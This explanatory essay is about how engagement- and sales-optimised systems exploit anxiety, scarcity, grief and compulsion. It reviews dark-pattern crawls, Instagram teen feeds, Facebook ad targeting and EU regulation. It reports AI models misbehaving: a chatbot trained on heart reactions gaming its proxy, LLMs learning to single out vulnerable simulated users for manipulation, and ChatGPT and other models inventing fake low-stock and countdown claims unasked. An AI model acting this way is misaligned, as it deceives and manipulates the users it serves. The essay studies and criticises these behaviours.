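# How optimised AI systems exploit anxiety, scarcity, grief and addiction

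## How a system optimised for engagement or sales comes to exploit psychological states

Companies optimise online shops, social media feeds, betting apps and chatbots in much the same way. They pick something they can count, such as sales, minutes of use or return visits, and keep changing the product to increase it. Someone who is anxious, newly bereaved, worried about missing a chance or unable to stop may respond to these changes by clicking, paying or staying when they otherwise would not. A product can come to depend on those moments, whether or not a designer planned it.

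Any such case raises questions about where the tactic came from, whether it changed what people did, and whether they would have objected on thinking it over. These have to be answered separately, because a designer can build a manipulative screen that has no effect on users, and people may be glad of what a persuasive message led them to do.

### Proxies, tests and training

Companies find it hard to measure what users gain from a product, so they measure something related to it, called a proxy. For much consumer software, the proxy is engagement, meaning recorded use such as time spent, messages, clicks and return visits.

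A recommender system is the software that decides which posts, videos or products each user sees, and in what order. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) explains that such systems usually infer what a person likes from past behaviour, such as watch time, views, likes and comments, and that the platform can sell advertising space against the same activity. The same data therefore indicates both the user's taste and the company's income, though it gives only a guess about the taste. That guess can be a good one. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller order, though the gains were uneven.

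Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change raises the proxy. Software randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one, and the company keeps whichever scores better. Because assignment is random, a difference in scores too large to be explained by chance very probably comes from the change.

Reinforcement learning can change a product's behaviour without anyone specifying the new behaviour. A model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training Meta's chatbot this way. They used the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply as their proxy, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active the following week. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. From a million past exchanges,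 the team built a reward model, a second program that estimates how likely a reply is to earn one. They used its scores to train the chatbot, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained hardest for hearts earned 28% more of them than the baseline, and a milder version earned 9.7% more.

These are relative gains, so 28% means roughly 1.28 hearts per thousand replies instead of 1. The evidence for the smaller gain is weaker than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. The experiment assigned whole users to versions, and one user can supply many prompts.

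### Where a tactic comes from

People design some tactics deliberately. In confirmshaming, a dialog box uses emotional wording to imply that the user's choice is a disappointment. It is a form of deceptive design, which uses interfaces to steer people into choices they did not intend. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) groups it with other "relationship-based" patterns, which exploit the human impulse to form and look after relationships. When people design a tactic, a memo or mock-up may show what they intended.

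A test can also select a tactic whose effect nobody foresaw. Suppose a marketing team writes twenty reminder emails with no theory behind any of them. One happens to suggest that something may be wrong with the reader's account, and it brings the most people back, so the company sends that one from then on. Its records will show that the email performed best, but may not include the reason.

In the third route, a model learns the tactic during training. The heart-trained chatbot is a mild example. Han and colleagues noticed that it said goodbye too often, a habit the team had neither asked for nor wanted. It used phrases such as "bye, sending love!", sometimes turn after turn when a user had typed gibberish. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.8%. This happened because users in the training data tended to leave a heart as they closed a conversation, so messages containing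 "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one.

The same experiment shows that a learned change can be strongest in emotional uses. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 16% in the most heavily trained version. These results do not establish harm, because the researchers did not measure whether users were better or worse off, and the chatbot ended conversations early rather than prolonging them. They are good evidence for the narrower claim that a model can learn a way of dealing with people from a proxy alone.

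Real products mix these routes. A person may write the message, a test may select it, and a model may then learn when to send it. This makes intent hard to assign. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) discusses a proposal under which a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, which would separate systematic manipulation from accident. The winning email falls between the two, because it works systematically even though there was no plan to frighten anybody. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) usefully separates incentives from intent. A system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward depends on what they do.

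### How anxiety, scarcity, grief and compulsion change choices

Anxiety pulls attention toward threat. *Anxiety, Cognitive Biases, and Evaluative Conditioning* cites a meta-analysis of more than 170 studies, which found that anxious people's attention was moderately biased (0.45 standard deviations) toward threatening material shown for half a second or less. Anxiety also seems to make certainty more attractive. In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* (Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues, 2017), 25 patients and 23 healthy volunteers chose between gambles and safe options. The patients avoided risk more than the volunteers did, but were no more averse to losses.

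Anxious people may also keep avoiding something even when they lose out by doing so. In the experiment behind *Stress Makes the Difference*, more anxious participants avoided just as much when avoidance carried a loss, unlike less anxious participants. *Mechanistic Non-Response After Psychotherapy for Anxiety Disorders* explains the persistence of such habits in the usual clinical way. Checking and seeking reassurance bring immediate relief, and the relief strengthens the habit. An app that always has something new to check fits this pattern closely, though the clinical literature is not about apps.

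Anxiety has mixed effects on decisions, so anxious people are not simply easier to influence. *Neither Threat of Shock nor Acute Psychosocial Stress Affects Ambiguity Attitudes* found no effect from either stressor, though the participants who tolerated uncertainty worst were, unexpectedly, more likely to choose the lottery with unknown odds. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of experiments that use the threat of electric shocks to make people anxious, reports one study in which participants under threat answered before seeing all the options and other work in which they slowed down.

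A scarcity claim is a message that stock, time or places are running out. Without one, a shopper can keep looking and lose nothing, but the claim implies that she may lose the item if she waits. Hurrying can be sensible if the claim is true. A false claim hurries her just as much for no benefit, because she had time to finish comparing. The shock experiment on premature answers is suggestive evidence here, but it used a threat of pain, which is very different from a stock counter.

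Maccallum and Bonanno (2015), in *The Economics of Losing a Loved One*, asked 75 bereaved people to choose between a small sum now and a larger one later. Those with more symptoms of prolonged grief, a lasting and disabling form, were more inclined to take the immediate money. The study is correlational, so strong impatience might precede the loss and make recovery harder. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people with prolonged grief have trouble imagining specific good events in their own future, which would also make later money worth less to them. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus likens the craving for reunion with the dead person to the craving in alcoholism.

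Compulsive use here means continuing to use a system despite wanting to stop or cut down; it is not a diagnosis. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) proposes a loop in which time spent with a chatbot deepens emotional reliance, which leads to more time spent with it. Once someone is in this loop, their choice to keep using the chatbot is weak evidence of what they want.

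The laboratory effects are moderate and in places contradictory, and none of these experiments tested a commercial message, so a company could not build much from the published results. Optimisation, however, requires only that some people in some state respond to some version of the product, and that measured engagement or sales rise when they do.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

A company that wants happy users can fail to notice when they are unhappy, because usage alone doesn't show whether people are glad to be using its product. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The well-meaning host refills it, but can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves chips or was hoping someone would take them away. The host could refill a salad bowl without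 this worry, even though it would look just as empty.

Their model splits a user into an impulsive part, which they call system 1, and a considered part, system 2, whose preferences they count as the person's real ones. The user meets a stream of items such as posts or videos. If an item appeals to the impulsive part, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Only when it does not appeal does the considered part get to decide whether to leave. Four quantities drive the result:

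- v is the average value of an item to the considered part.
- W is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the considered part still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive part. The authors call this "moreishness".

A session then has two stretches. In the wanted stretch the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. Then the considered part has had enough, but the impulsive part may carry on for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs W in lost time. Adding up gives the average session length T and the average net benefit S:

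T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Both p and q lengthen the session, but one increases the benefit and the other reduces it. Invented numbers can illustrate this, with v = 3 and W = 1 throughout.

| Content | q | p | Session length (items) | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
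| Hooks the impulsive part | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |
| Longest session the user will accept | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The platform sees session length but not the user's benefit. Suppose two redesigns each double the average session from two items to four, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it. An A/B test on session length would score them as equal successes. If the platform keeps raising moreishness (p), engagement climbs until the user's benefit reaches zero. Past that point the considered part of the user refuses to open the app at all, so the company would see steady growth and then users who quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with a benefit of exactly zero.

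The platform in the model is designed only to help its users, but it goes wrong because it assumes that their behaviour shows what they prefer. Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a long series of instructional videos may replace one short video that would have been enough. Engagement can also be a good guide if no content strongly tempts users to keep consuming it and all of it has similar value.

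Session length alone cannot show whether people value the time they spend on a platform or stay on impulse. For other evidence, a company can survey people after long sessions or look at how many users turn up at all, since longer sessions among fewer visitors are a bad sign. It can also insert a prompt to take a break. People who still want to be there will mostly carry on, while those held only by impulse will tend to leave.

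Users have only a poor way to influence such a system themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a person who opens a music app to hear something calm while working, after which autoplay takes over. If less suitable music keeps the app running longer, the person can steer the algorithm towards their considered preferences only by using the app less often, which means losing some of the benefit they wanted from it.

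The two-part user is a simplification, and *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) uses a looser one, in which "enrichment" is whatever the user really wishes to optimise and "temptation" is the immediate pull of an item. A more serious limit is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume the considered part of the user forecasts the whole visit correctly and stays away if it would lose by going. On average, then, no user in the model ends up worse off than if the app did not exist, but people who use it compulsively and cannot stay away lack that protection. The model also leaves out habit formation, and Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness lacks some properties of addiction. The model probably understates the harm to the heaviest users.

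### An average that hides 2% of users

The model concerns a conflict inside one person. Averages over many people hide something as well, and simple arithmetic shows how much.

Suppose half of an app's users come back in a given week. The company tries a new message hinting that something needs their attention. For 2% of users, who are prone to worry, the message raises the chance of returning by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. The other 98% ignore it. The overall return rate rises by 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points.

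That gain is small, but a large company can detect it. By the standard formula, a test needs about 109,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a gain of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The group that received the message would contain about 2,180 of the worriers, about 650 of whom would return only because of the message. The dashboard shows a return rate of 50.6% with the message and 50% without it, so the company ships the message.

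The totals don't show which users the message moved. A message that nudged every user by 0.6 points would have produced the same 50.6% as one that worked mainly on users prone to worry. Splitting the results by proneness to worry would reveal the difference at once, but the test gives no reason to try that split, and the company may not have labelled its users that way.

If the message also slightly irritates the other 98%, making each of them one point less likely to return, the average effect is 0.6 − 0.98, or about −0.4 points. A test of the same size would almost never show a significant gain, so the company drops the message and accidentally protects the other 2%.

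Targeting, or treating people differently according to what the system infers about them, removes the protection. A system that can identify the 2% sends the message only to them, so it gains the full 0.6 points without the offsetting loss. To do this, it needs only data that correlates with a strong response, perhaps late-night visits or repeated checking, and not a concept of worry. The numbers here are invented and a 30-point effect is large, but the selective behaviour has appeared in the laboratory. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that chatbots trained on simulated users, only 2% of whom rewarded harmful replies, learned to single those users out.

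### What counts as exploitation

Raising the metric doesn't by itself make the message exploitative, since the worried recipients may have been glad of the reminder. Exploitation here means using a state that weakens a person's judgement to obtain behaviour that serves the operator and that the person would reject on reflection. All of these conditions must hold. A reminder to take medicine may work through anxiety and still be what the patient wants. A dull, confusing contract may serve the company against the customer's wishes without relying on any special state, in which case it is objectionable for reasons other than exploitation.

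*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The definition of exploitation draws partly on incentives and harm. It leaves out intent because a test or a training run can produce the tactic without anyone intending it. Omitting covertness is harder to defend, since the most influential account of manipulation defines it as "hidden influence". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* accepts that more covertness will on average bring more manipulation, but warns that relying on covertness alone can backfire. A countdown timer can make a person feel hurried even when they know it is fake.

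One objection is that all persuasion uses emotion. Charities show photographs of hungry children, health campaigns frighten smokers, and a theatre that really has four seats left says so to make people hurry. If appealing to feelings is exploitation, then nearly all advertising is exploitative, and so is much of friendship. Limiting the term to the bad cases means somebody has to decide which wishes are a person's real ones, and the critic of manipulation then starts to look paternalistic.

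The first half of the objection does not apply, because the definition does not mention emotion. Fear can improve judgement when it directs attention to a real danger, and many smokers would, on reflection, be glad that a campaign frightened them. The chips model also allows for this. In one of its examples, content that hooks the impulsive part of the user is also more enjoyable for the considered part. If we use the starting numbers from the table and each item's value rises by 2p, the user's benefit climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero at about 0.88, where a platform maximising engagement would stop. This user wants some appeal to impulse, but as p rises from 0.5 to 0.88 the platform gains while the user's benefit falls.

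The charge of paternalism has more force. Nobody can directly observe what a person would prefer on reflection, and regret is unreliable evidence of it, because people often judge a purchase by how it turned out rather than by whether it was sensible when they made it. But the standard is the person's own, and people often leave a record of it. They set time limits, cancel subscriptions, ask a company to stop writing to them, or say in a survey that they meant to leave an hour earlier. With such a record, an investigator can say that a tactic worked against the user without imposing anyone else's values, which is usually impossible from clicks alone.

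## Scarcity claims on shopping pages, and chatbots that write them unasked

Online shops mostly make scarcity claims with countdown timers, low-stock notices, and messages about what other customers are viewing or buying. These claims are either true or false, so an investigator can often check them without knowing what the shopper would want on reflection.

### How the messages work

Each of these messages can make waiting seem more costly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pair of boots is worth $20 more to a shopper than its price, and that another evening comparing shops would save her $5 on average. If there is a 5% chance that the boots will sell out in the meantime, waiting has an expected cost of $1, so she should keep looking. A notice that only two pairs remain might raise her estimate of that chance to 40%. The expected cost then seems to be $8, so she buys. Buying now leaves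 her $3 better off on average if the 40% estimate is right, but $4 worse off if the shop made up the notice and the chance was 5% all along.

Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, strengthens the effect. A shopper who already thinks of the boots as hers will feel a sell-out as a loss. If she gives that loss double weight, the chance of a sell-out needed to make her buy drops from 25% to 12.5%. Calm shoppers may be just as susceptible as anxious ones, since the anxious patients in Charpentier's gambling experiment were no more loss-averse than the healthy volunteers.

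A timer also leaves shoppers less time to compare shops. Someone with ten minutes before her basket "expires" may look at one rival instead of five.

Messages about other customers lead shoppers to infer things about the product. If 35 people have put a pair of boots in their baskets, a shopper may conclude that the boots are good and could soon sell out. Both conclusions are reasonable if the number is real. Mathur and colleagues (2019) argue in *Dark Patterns at Scale* that deadlines combined with stock notices and news of other buyers produce a strong fear of missing out (FOMO), the unease that others have something valuable or that one is about to lose it.

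### What a crawl of 11,000 shops found

Mathur and colleagues wrote software that opened product pages on about 11,000 English-language shopping sites, added items to the basket and went on towards the checkout, saving the text along the way. The researchers grouped similar text by computer, then read through the groups for deceptive design. They found 1,818 instances on 1,254 sites, or 11.1% of the sites. Of these instances, 1,160 were urgency or scarcity messages.

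| Message | Instances | Websites | Shown to be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown timer | 393 | 361 | 157 |
| Limited-time offer with no stated deadline | 88 | 84 | not tested |
| Low stock | 632 | 581 | 17 |
| High demand | 47 | 43 | not tested |
| Other customers' activity | 313 | 264 | 29 |

The team sent the software back every four hours for five days to find false claims. They counted a timer as false if the same offer continued after the timer reset or ran out. When the figure in a stock notice changed between visits, they checked how the page produced it. Sixteen of the 17 false notices showed a number that fell on a fixed schedule, and the other showed a random number. Many of the false claims about how many people were "currently viewing" a product also used random numbers. The second-hand clothes shop thredUP announced recent sales using made-up names and places, always for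 the same list of products.

By these tests, 40% of the timers were false, but only 3% of the stock notices were. The lower figure doesn't show that stock notices are more often true, because outsiders can watch a timer run out but can't check a shop's stock. The researchers left out stock figures that never changed and customer-activity messages that came from the shop's own server, so their counts of false stock notices and false activity messages are minimums.

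The false stock figures are good evidence of deliberate design, because nobody accidentally writes code that lowers an invented number on a schedule. But the shop owner may not have written that code. Eight of the 17 sites used ready-made add-ons popular with Shopify shops, such as Hurrify and Booster, and an owner could install one without looking closely at where its numbers came from.

Some claims are only technically true. Mattress Firm ran a countdown to the end of a "flash sale", but most of the discounted products stayed the same from day to day. A deadline can also be real only because the shop chose to impose it. The crawl counted such messages whether or not they were true, so 11.1% is not a rate of false claims. The data also date from 2018 and 2019, and the crawl did not measure whether the messages increased sales.

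### ChatGPT builds a shoe shop

Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2025), in *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, tested whether ChatGPT would add such tactics to a page without being asked. They recruited 20 people with some programming knowledge to work for a fictitious company that sold well-known brands of trainers and one model of its own, "The Schu". Half had ChatGPT build a product page, and the other half had it build a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant then went back to ChatGPT twice to ask for a page that would sell more of the company's shoe or bring in more subscribers. They used the free version, which ran GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model after heavy use.

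The researchers kept only sessions with neutral prompts. A prompt could state a business goal, such as getting more people to buy, but it could not mention a design element like a button, ask for a change like enlarging one, or use words like "force". They collected 50 sessions and discarded 30 for breaking these rules or for other faults, such as missing files.

Fourteen of the 20 first versions contained no deceptive design. After the two further requests, all 20 pages contained some, with an average of five patterns and a maximum of nine. Of the 101 patterns in the final pages, 26 were scarcity or urgency messages: 11 limited-time offers, seven low-stock notices, six claims of high demand and two countdown timers. ChatGPT had no stock or sales records, so it made all of these up. In one session it recommended a timer or a message such as "Only a few left!" and said the purpose was to create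 FOMO.

ChatGPT gave only one of the 20 participants anything like a warning. It said a pre-ticked newsletter box needed careful handling "to avoid negative reactions". Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages. When the researchers asked directly about morality, four participants voiced concern. Two objected to fake reviews or ratings, one to flashing offers that made the newsletter hard to decline, and one to "unneeded urgency". Most participants thought whoever wrote the prompts should be held responsible for any harm.

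The researchers counted some mild patterns, such as putting the company's own shoe first on the page, so "all 20 sites" sounds worse than it is. Their prompts were neutral about method, but they asked twice for a page that would influence customers more, which is a form of pressure even without any mention of a timer.

A developer could defend invented prices as placeholders more easily than invented stock notices, because a shop has to replace a made-up price before it can trade. A false "only 3 left" can stay on the page indefinitely without breaking anything. To remove it, the owner would have to know that it was there and that it was false.

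In a small follow-up, the researchers fed the prompts from five of the sessions to two competing models.

| Model | Deceptive patterns on five final pages | Scarcity and urgency messages among them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original sessions) | 30 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5 | 1 |

Gemini's count is low partly because it sometimes described a change without making it in the code. Claude was the only model to give an explicit ethical and legal warning, which it did once, after building the aggressive page. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4o because the researchers deliberately included the sessions in which it had produced the most patterns, so a second run of GPT-4o on the same prompts would probably also have scored lower.

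### Tests of later models

In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-V3. The models generated 1,080 parts of shopping pages, such as search boxes, baskets and deal banners, and interaction designers checked every one. Of these, 55.8% contained at least one deceptive design. DeepSeek-V3 produced the fewest, and Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most.

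A third of the prompts gave no goal, a third listed business goals such as maximising sales and time on site, and a third listed principles of usable design. Compared with prompts that gave no goal, business goals raised the share of parts with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points, and usability principles lowered it by 5.8. Since the groups were equal in size, the shares work out at about 52.5% with no goal, 68.3% with business goals and 46.7% with usability principles.

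That half includes many things other than scarcity claims. The most common strategy was to use colour or hidden information to push people towards a choice. Chen and colleagues also counted a basket with no way to remove an item, and a product rating shown without the number of reviews. A hurried programmer could leave out the remove button or the review count without meaning to manipulate anybody. Deal banners, where one would expect urgency, were among the worst parts, along with membership sign-up and cancellation. The developers of all four models have since replaced them, so these rates may not hold for the systems in use now.

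A model that produces these tactics can also remove them. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the code of 26 sample designs, most of them manipulative, and repeatedly asked it to make them less so. With a detailed prompt, after three rounds the model had removed the manipulation completely in 72% of cases and partly in another 19%. It had removed all countdown timers by the second round. In 3% of cases, the model broke the page, invented facts or changed essential information.

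GPT-4o could identify a manipulative timer when asked to look for manipulation, but it didn't apply that ability in the shoe-shop study, where people asked it to generate sales. In a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, adding human values to the model's instructions reduced deceptive design more than explicitly telling it to avoid such designs. Rewriting the page is a limited remedy for scarcity claims because it is usually impossible to tell from the code alone whether a stock notice is true, so a tool that deletes every notice will sometimes delete useful information.

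### Habits learned from the web

None of these researchers trained a model to sell anything. Krauß and colleagues think the models reproduced material from their training data, which includes both shopping pages and writing about why urgency and scarcity work. They also note that designers tend to copy successful sites. The crawl fits this account, since deceptive design was more common on popular shopping sites than on obscure ones.

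Sales tests probably helped to shape that material. A shop that runs A/B tests keeps a countdown timer if it increases boot sales, other shops copy the timer, and marketers publish advice recommending it. A language model trained on these pages and advice can then produce a timer for a shop that has never run a test. That shop's owner gets a tactic already optimised at other companies, without seeing their data or deciding to hurry anyone.

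Neither Krauß nor Chen traced a message back to an A/B test, and neither retrained a model without such pages to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Models also differ even though their developers draw on much the same web, which suggests that web text is not the whole explanation. Later training may also matter. Because 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied, pages full of urgency could score well if developers reward answers that users like.

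These experiments help show where the tactic comes from. But no real customer saw the pages, so the experiments don't test whether a chatbot's "only a few left" makes people buy, or whether the buyers regret it.

### Scarcity claims for one shopper

Krauß and colleagues warn of the risk of "computational deceptive design", in which a shop uses a language model to rewrite its page for each visitor. The model might use cookies and other data to identify visitors who are probably short of time and show a countdown timer only to them. Krauß and colleagues also cite Narayanan and colleagues (2020), who reported that personalised deceptive designs were rare in practice, presumably because companies still had easier gains to pursue.

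Outsiders can't easily tell how rare these messages are. Mathur's software visited every shop from computers on one university campus, so it could have missed messages shown only to other kinds of customers. A shop would have the same reason to target its messages as the company in the earlier example, which messaged only its worried users.

A crude version that responds to a person's behaviour already exists. Both ChatGPT and Gemini proposed pop-ups that appear when a visitor seems about to leave, for example when the mouse moves towards the tab's close button. Companion apps can similarly send messages that play on the fear of missing out when a user says goodbye.

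### The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that an annex lists 52 practices always considered unfair and gives ten examples of banned dark patterns, including misleading claims about availability. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), another firm's summary, says the act would ban claims such as "Only 1 left" and "5 other customers are interested in this!" if they were fake.

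The 2005 directive already prohibits misleading practices, and Krauß and colleagues judged that several patterns in ChatGPT's pages broke current European law. The new list should make cases easier to prove. According to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a Romanian news report on a draft that Euronews saw before publication, authorities would no longer have to prove harm in each case. Such a ban also suits chatbot-written notices, where it may be impossible to show that anyone meant to deceive.

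That draft also banned repeated low-stock warnings during checkout. If the final text keeps this wording, the ban could cover true warnings as well as false ones. There is a reasonable case for that, because repeating an accurate warning puts more pressure on the shopper without adding information.

The Commission says manipulative tactics cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year and that more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps use them, as TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports. The figure in the 2019 crawl was 11.1%, but that crawl included many less popular shops and examined only text, so the difference does not show that the practice has grown.

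National authorities enforce the current rules. A companion proposal would let the Commission itself investigate infringements that harm consumers across at least two-thirds of member states, and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. According to Jones Day's *The European Commission Proposes An Offline And Digital Fairness Act* (2026), judges and authorities could also require a company to disclose how an online practice was designed, how it works and how it affects consumers' behaviour. An investigator could then ask for the stock records that Mathur's team could not see, and perhaps for the A/B tests that led a shop to keep its timer.

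None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and there is no timetable for adoption.

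## Instagram and teenagers who feel insecure

Ranking software fills each person's social media feed with the kinds of posts that have held their attention before, whereas a shop might show every customer the same countdown timer. If someone spends longer on posts about something that worries her, the software may show her more of them. The best-documented example is worry about body image on Instagram, Meta's photo and video app.

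### How a feed can follow a worry

Suppose a 15-year-old who dislikes her stomach opens Instagram. Among her friends' holiday photos she sees a picture of a fitness model and looks at it for three seconds instead of her usual two. She doesn't tap "like", comment or search for more, but the software records the extra second, predicts that similar posts will also hold her attention, and puts more of them in her feed. Each one gives her another chance to compare her body with someone else's and feel worse. If feeling worse makes her look even longer, the cycle speeds up.

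*TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) lists the signals that feed TikTok's recommender system, including likes, searches, watch time, replays, pauses and how fast a user swipes. The studies it reviews suggest that watch time may affect recommendations more than likes do.

A small difference in viewing time can greatly change what a feed shows. Suppose 3% of the girl's feed consists of body-focused posts, and each week the software resets the mix in proportion to the time she spent on each kind of post. She looks at body-focused posts 1.5 times as long as at others. Their share rises to 4.4% after one week, 6.5% after two and 9.5% after three, and within ten weeks they make up most of the feed. These numbers are invented, and real feeds also use many other signals.

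Like the system that messaged only its worried users, this software works without a label for anxiety, using only viewing times and a way to tell which posts are similar. Viewing times don't show whether a girl spent an extra second on a post because she was admiring a swimsuit or because she was dreading the summer.

In laboratory studies, anxious people's attention tends to go to threatening material, which gives some reason to think that worried users linger on it. Only evidence from real feeds can show whether the software then sends them more of it, and whether seeing more makes them more worried.

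### Meta's comparison of what teenagers saw

In the 2023–24 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. They then manually reviewed a sample of the posts those teenagers saw over three months. Reuters revealed the results in October 2025 in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), which the Deccan Chronicle carried in full.

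The researchers called a post "eating disorder adjacent" if it prominently displayed chests, buttocks or thighs, explicitly judged body types, or dealt with disordered eating or negative body image. The 223 teenagers who often felt bad saw more of these posts than the others did (10.5% of what they saw, compared with 3.3%). Instagram does not ban these posts, though Meta's advisers had urged it to limit how many of them teenagers see.

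The teenagers who felt worst also saw more content in Meta's categories of mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering. It made up 27% of what they saw, compared with 13.6% for their peers. This weakens any explanation that is purely about bodies. Teenagers who are older or follow edgier accounts might see more of all these kinds of content, although the gap was wider for body-focused posts.

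Another difficulty is that the survey question sorted teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, not by how insecure they were before they opened it. A confident girl who began to feel bad after her feed happened to fill with such posts would be in the same group as a girl who arrived insecure. Meta's researchers wrote that they could not establish the causal direction.

Meta's screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. The researchers found this unsurprising, since Meta had built the tools to catch rule-breaking posts and had only recently started on software to detect other sensitive content. Meta could hardly have used the screening tools to steer such content towards insecure teenagers, but the gap may have arisen through ranking software, which learns from behaviour and would not need those tools.

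Jenny Radesky, a professor of paediatrics at the University of Michigan who reviewed the study for Reuters, called its methods robust. She said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. The figures show that these teenagers saw more harmful content, but they don't show that Instagram keeps any record of who is vulnerable.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the research showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences and building safer platforms. He added that Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025, and pointed to its plan to follow the PG-13 film standard. Meta's tools had missed nearly all the posts that the researchers counted by hand, so these measures will help the 223 teenagers only if they cover those posts.

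### What Facebook told an advertiser in 2017

Ranking software can respond to a user's mood without identifying it, but Meta, called Facebook until 2021, has also deliberately studied young people's moods. On 1 May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked 23-page presentation that Facebook had prepared for a bank. According to Press Gazette, Facebook claimed in it that it could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". BetaNews reported that the data covered 1.9 million high-school pupils, 1.5 million students and 3 million young workers. The presentation also described young people building up their confidence from Monday to Thursday and broadcasting their achievements at the weekend.

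Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state. It said that an Australian researcher had analysed anonymous, aggregated data to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. It admitted that the research had bypassed its normal review.

Aggregated data would not let an advertiser pick out one unhappy girl, but an advertiser could use them to learn that young people work on their confidence early in the week, and advertise then.

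Private messages between staff cast some doubt on the denial. Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, quoted them in a letter to Mark Zuckerberg. While employees discussed how to answer the newspaper, Joel Kaplan, then a vice-president, asked whether they really couldn't confirm that Facebook didn't target people based on insecurity. Rob Sherman, the deputy chief privacy officer, replied, "That's correct, unfortunately."

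Grassley wrote that the public statement "appears misleading". Sherman may only have meant that he did not know. Both statements could also be true. Facebook might not let advertisers select "insecure" users, yet still show beauty advertisements to insecure girls if its software had learned that they were likely to click. The company could then truthfully deny offering the tool, but could not promise that insecurity had no effect on who saw an advertisement.

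Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's director of global public policy until 2017, told a Senate subcommittee under oath on 9 April 2025 that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless, and shared this with advertisers. If a 13-year-old girl deleted a selfie, she said, that was a good time to try to sell her a beauty product. *Former Exec Sarah Wynn-Williams Testifies on Facebook’s Courtship of China* (Lima-Strong, 2025) gives a transcript. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*, Meta called the testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims" and referred back to its 2017 denial.

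If she is right, people designed this tactic, and it went well beyond what Facebook admitted. Anonymous, aggregated data could not show that a particular girl had just deleted a selfie. But her knowledge of the company ends in 2017, and in that exchange she named no advertiser or campaign. Senator Richard Blumenthal said a document she had provided showed that the advertising division was developing tools to target insecure and depressed teenagers. Such a document would be stronger evidence than her recollection, but it would not show whether the advertisements led girls to buy anything.

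### Can a feed change how people feel?

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a one-week experiment that Facebook ran on 689,003 users in January 2012 without asking them. The software hid some of their friends' posts that contained a positive word for one group, and some that contained a negative word for another. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar proportion of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

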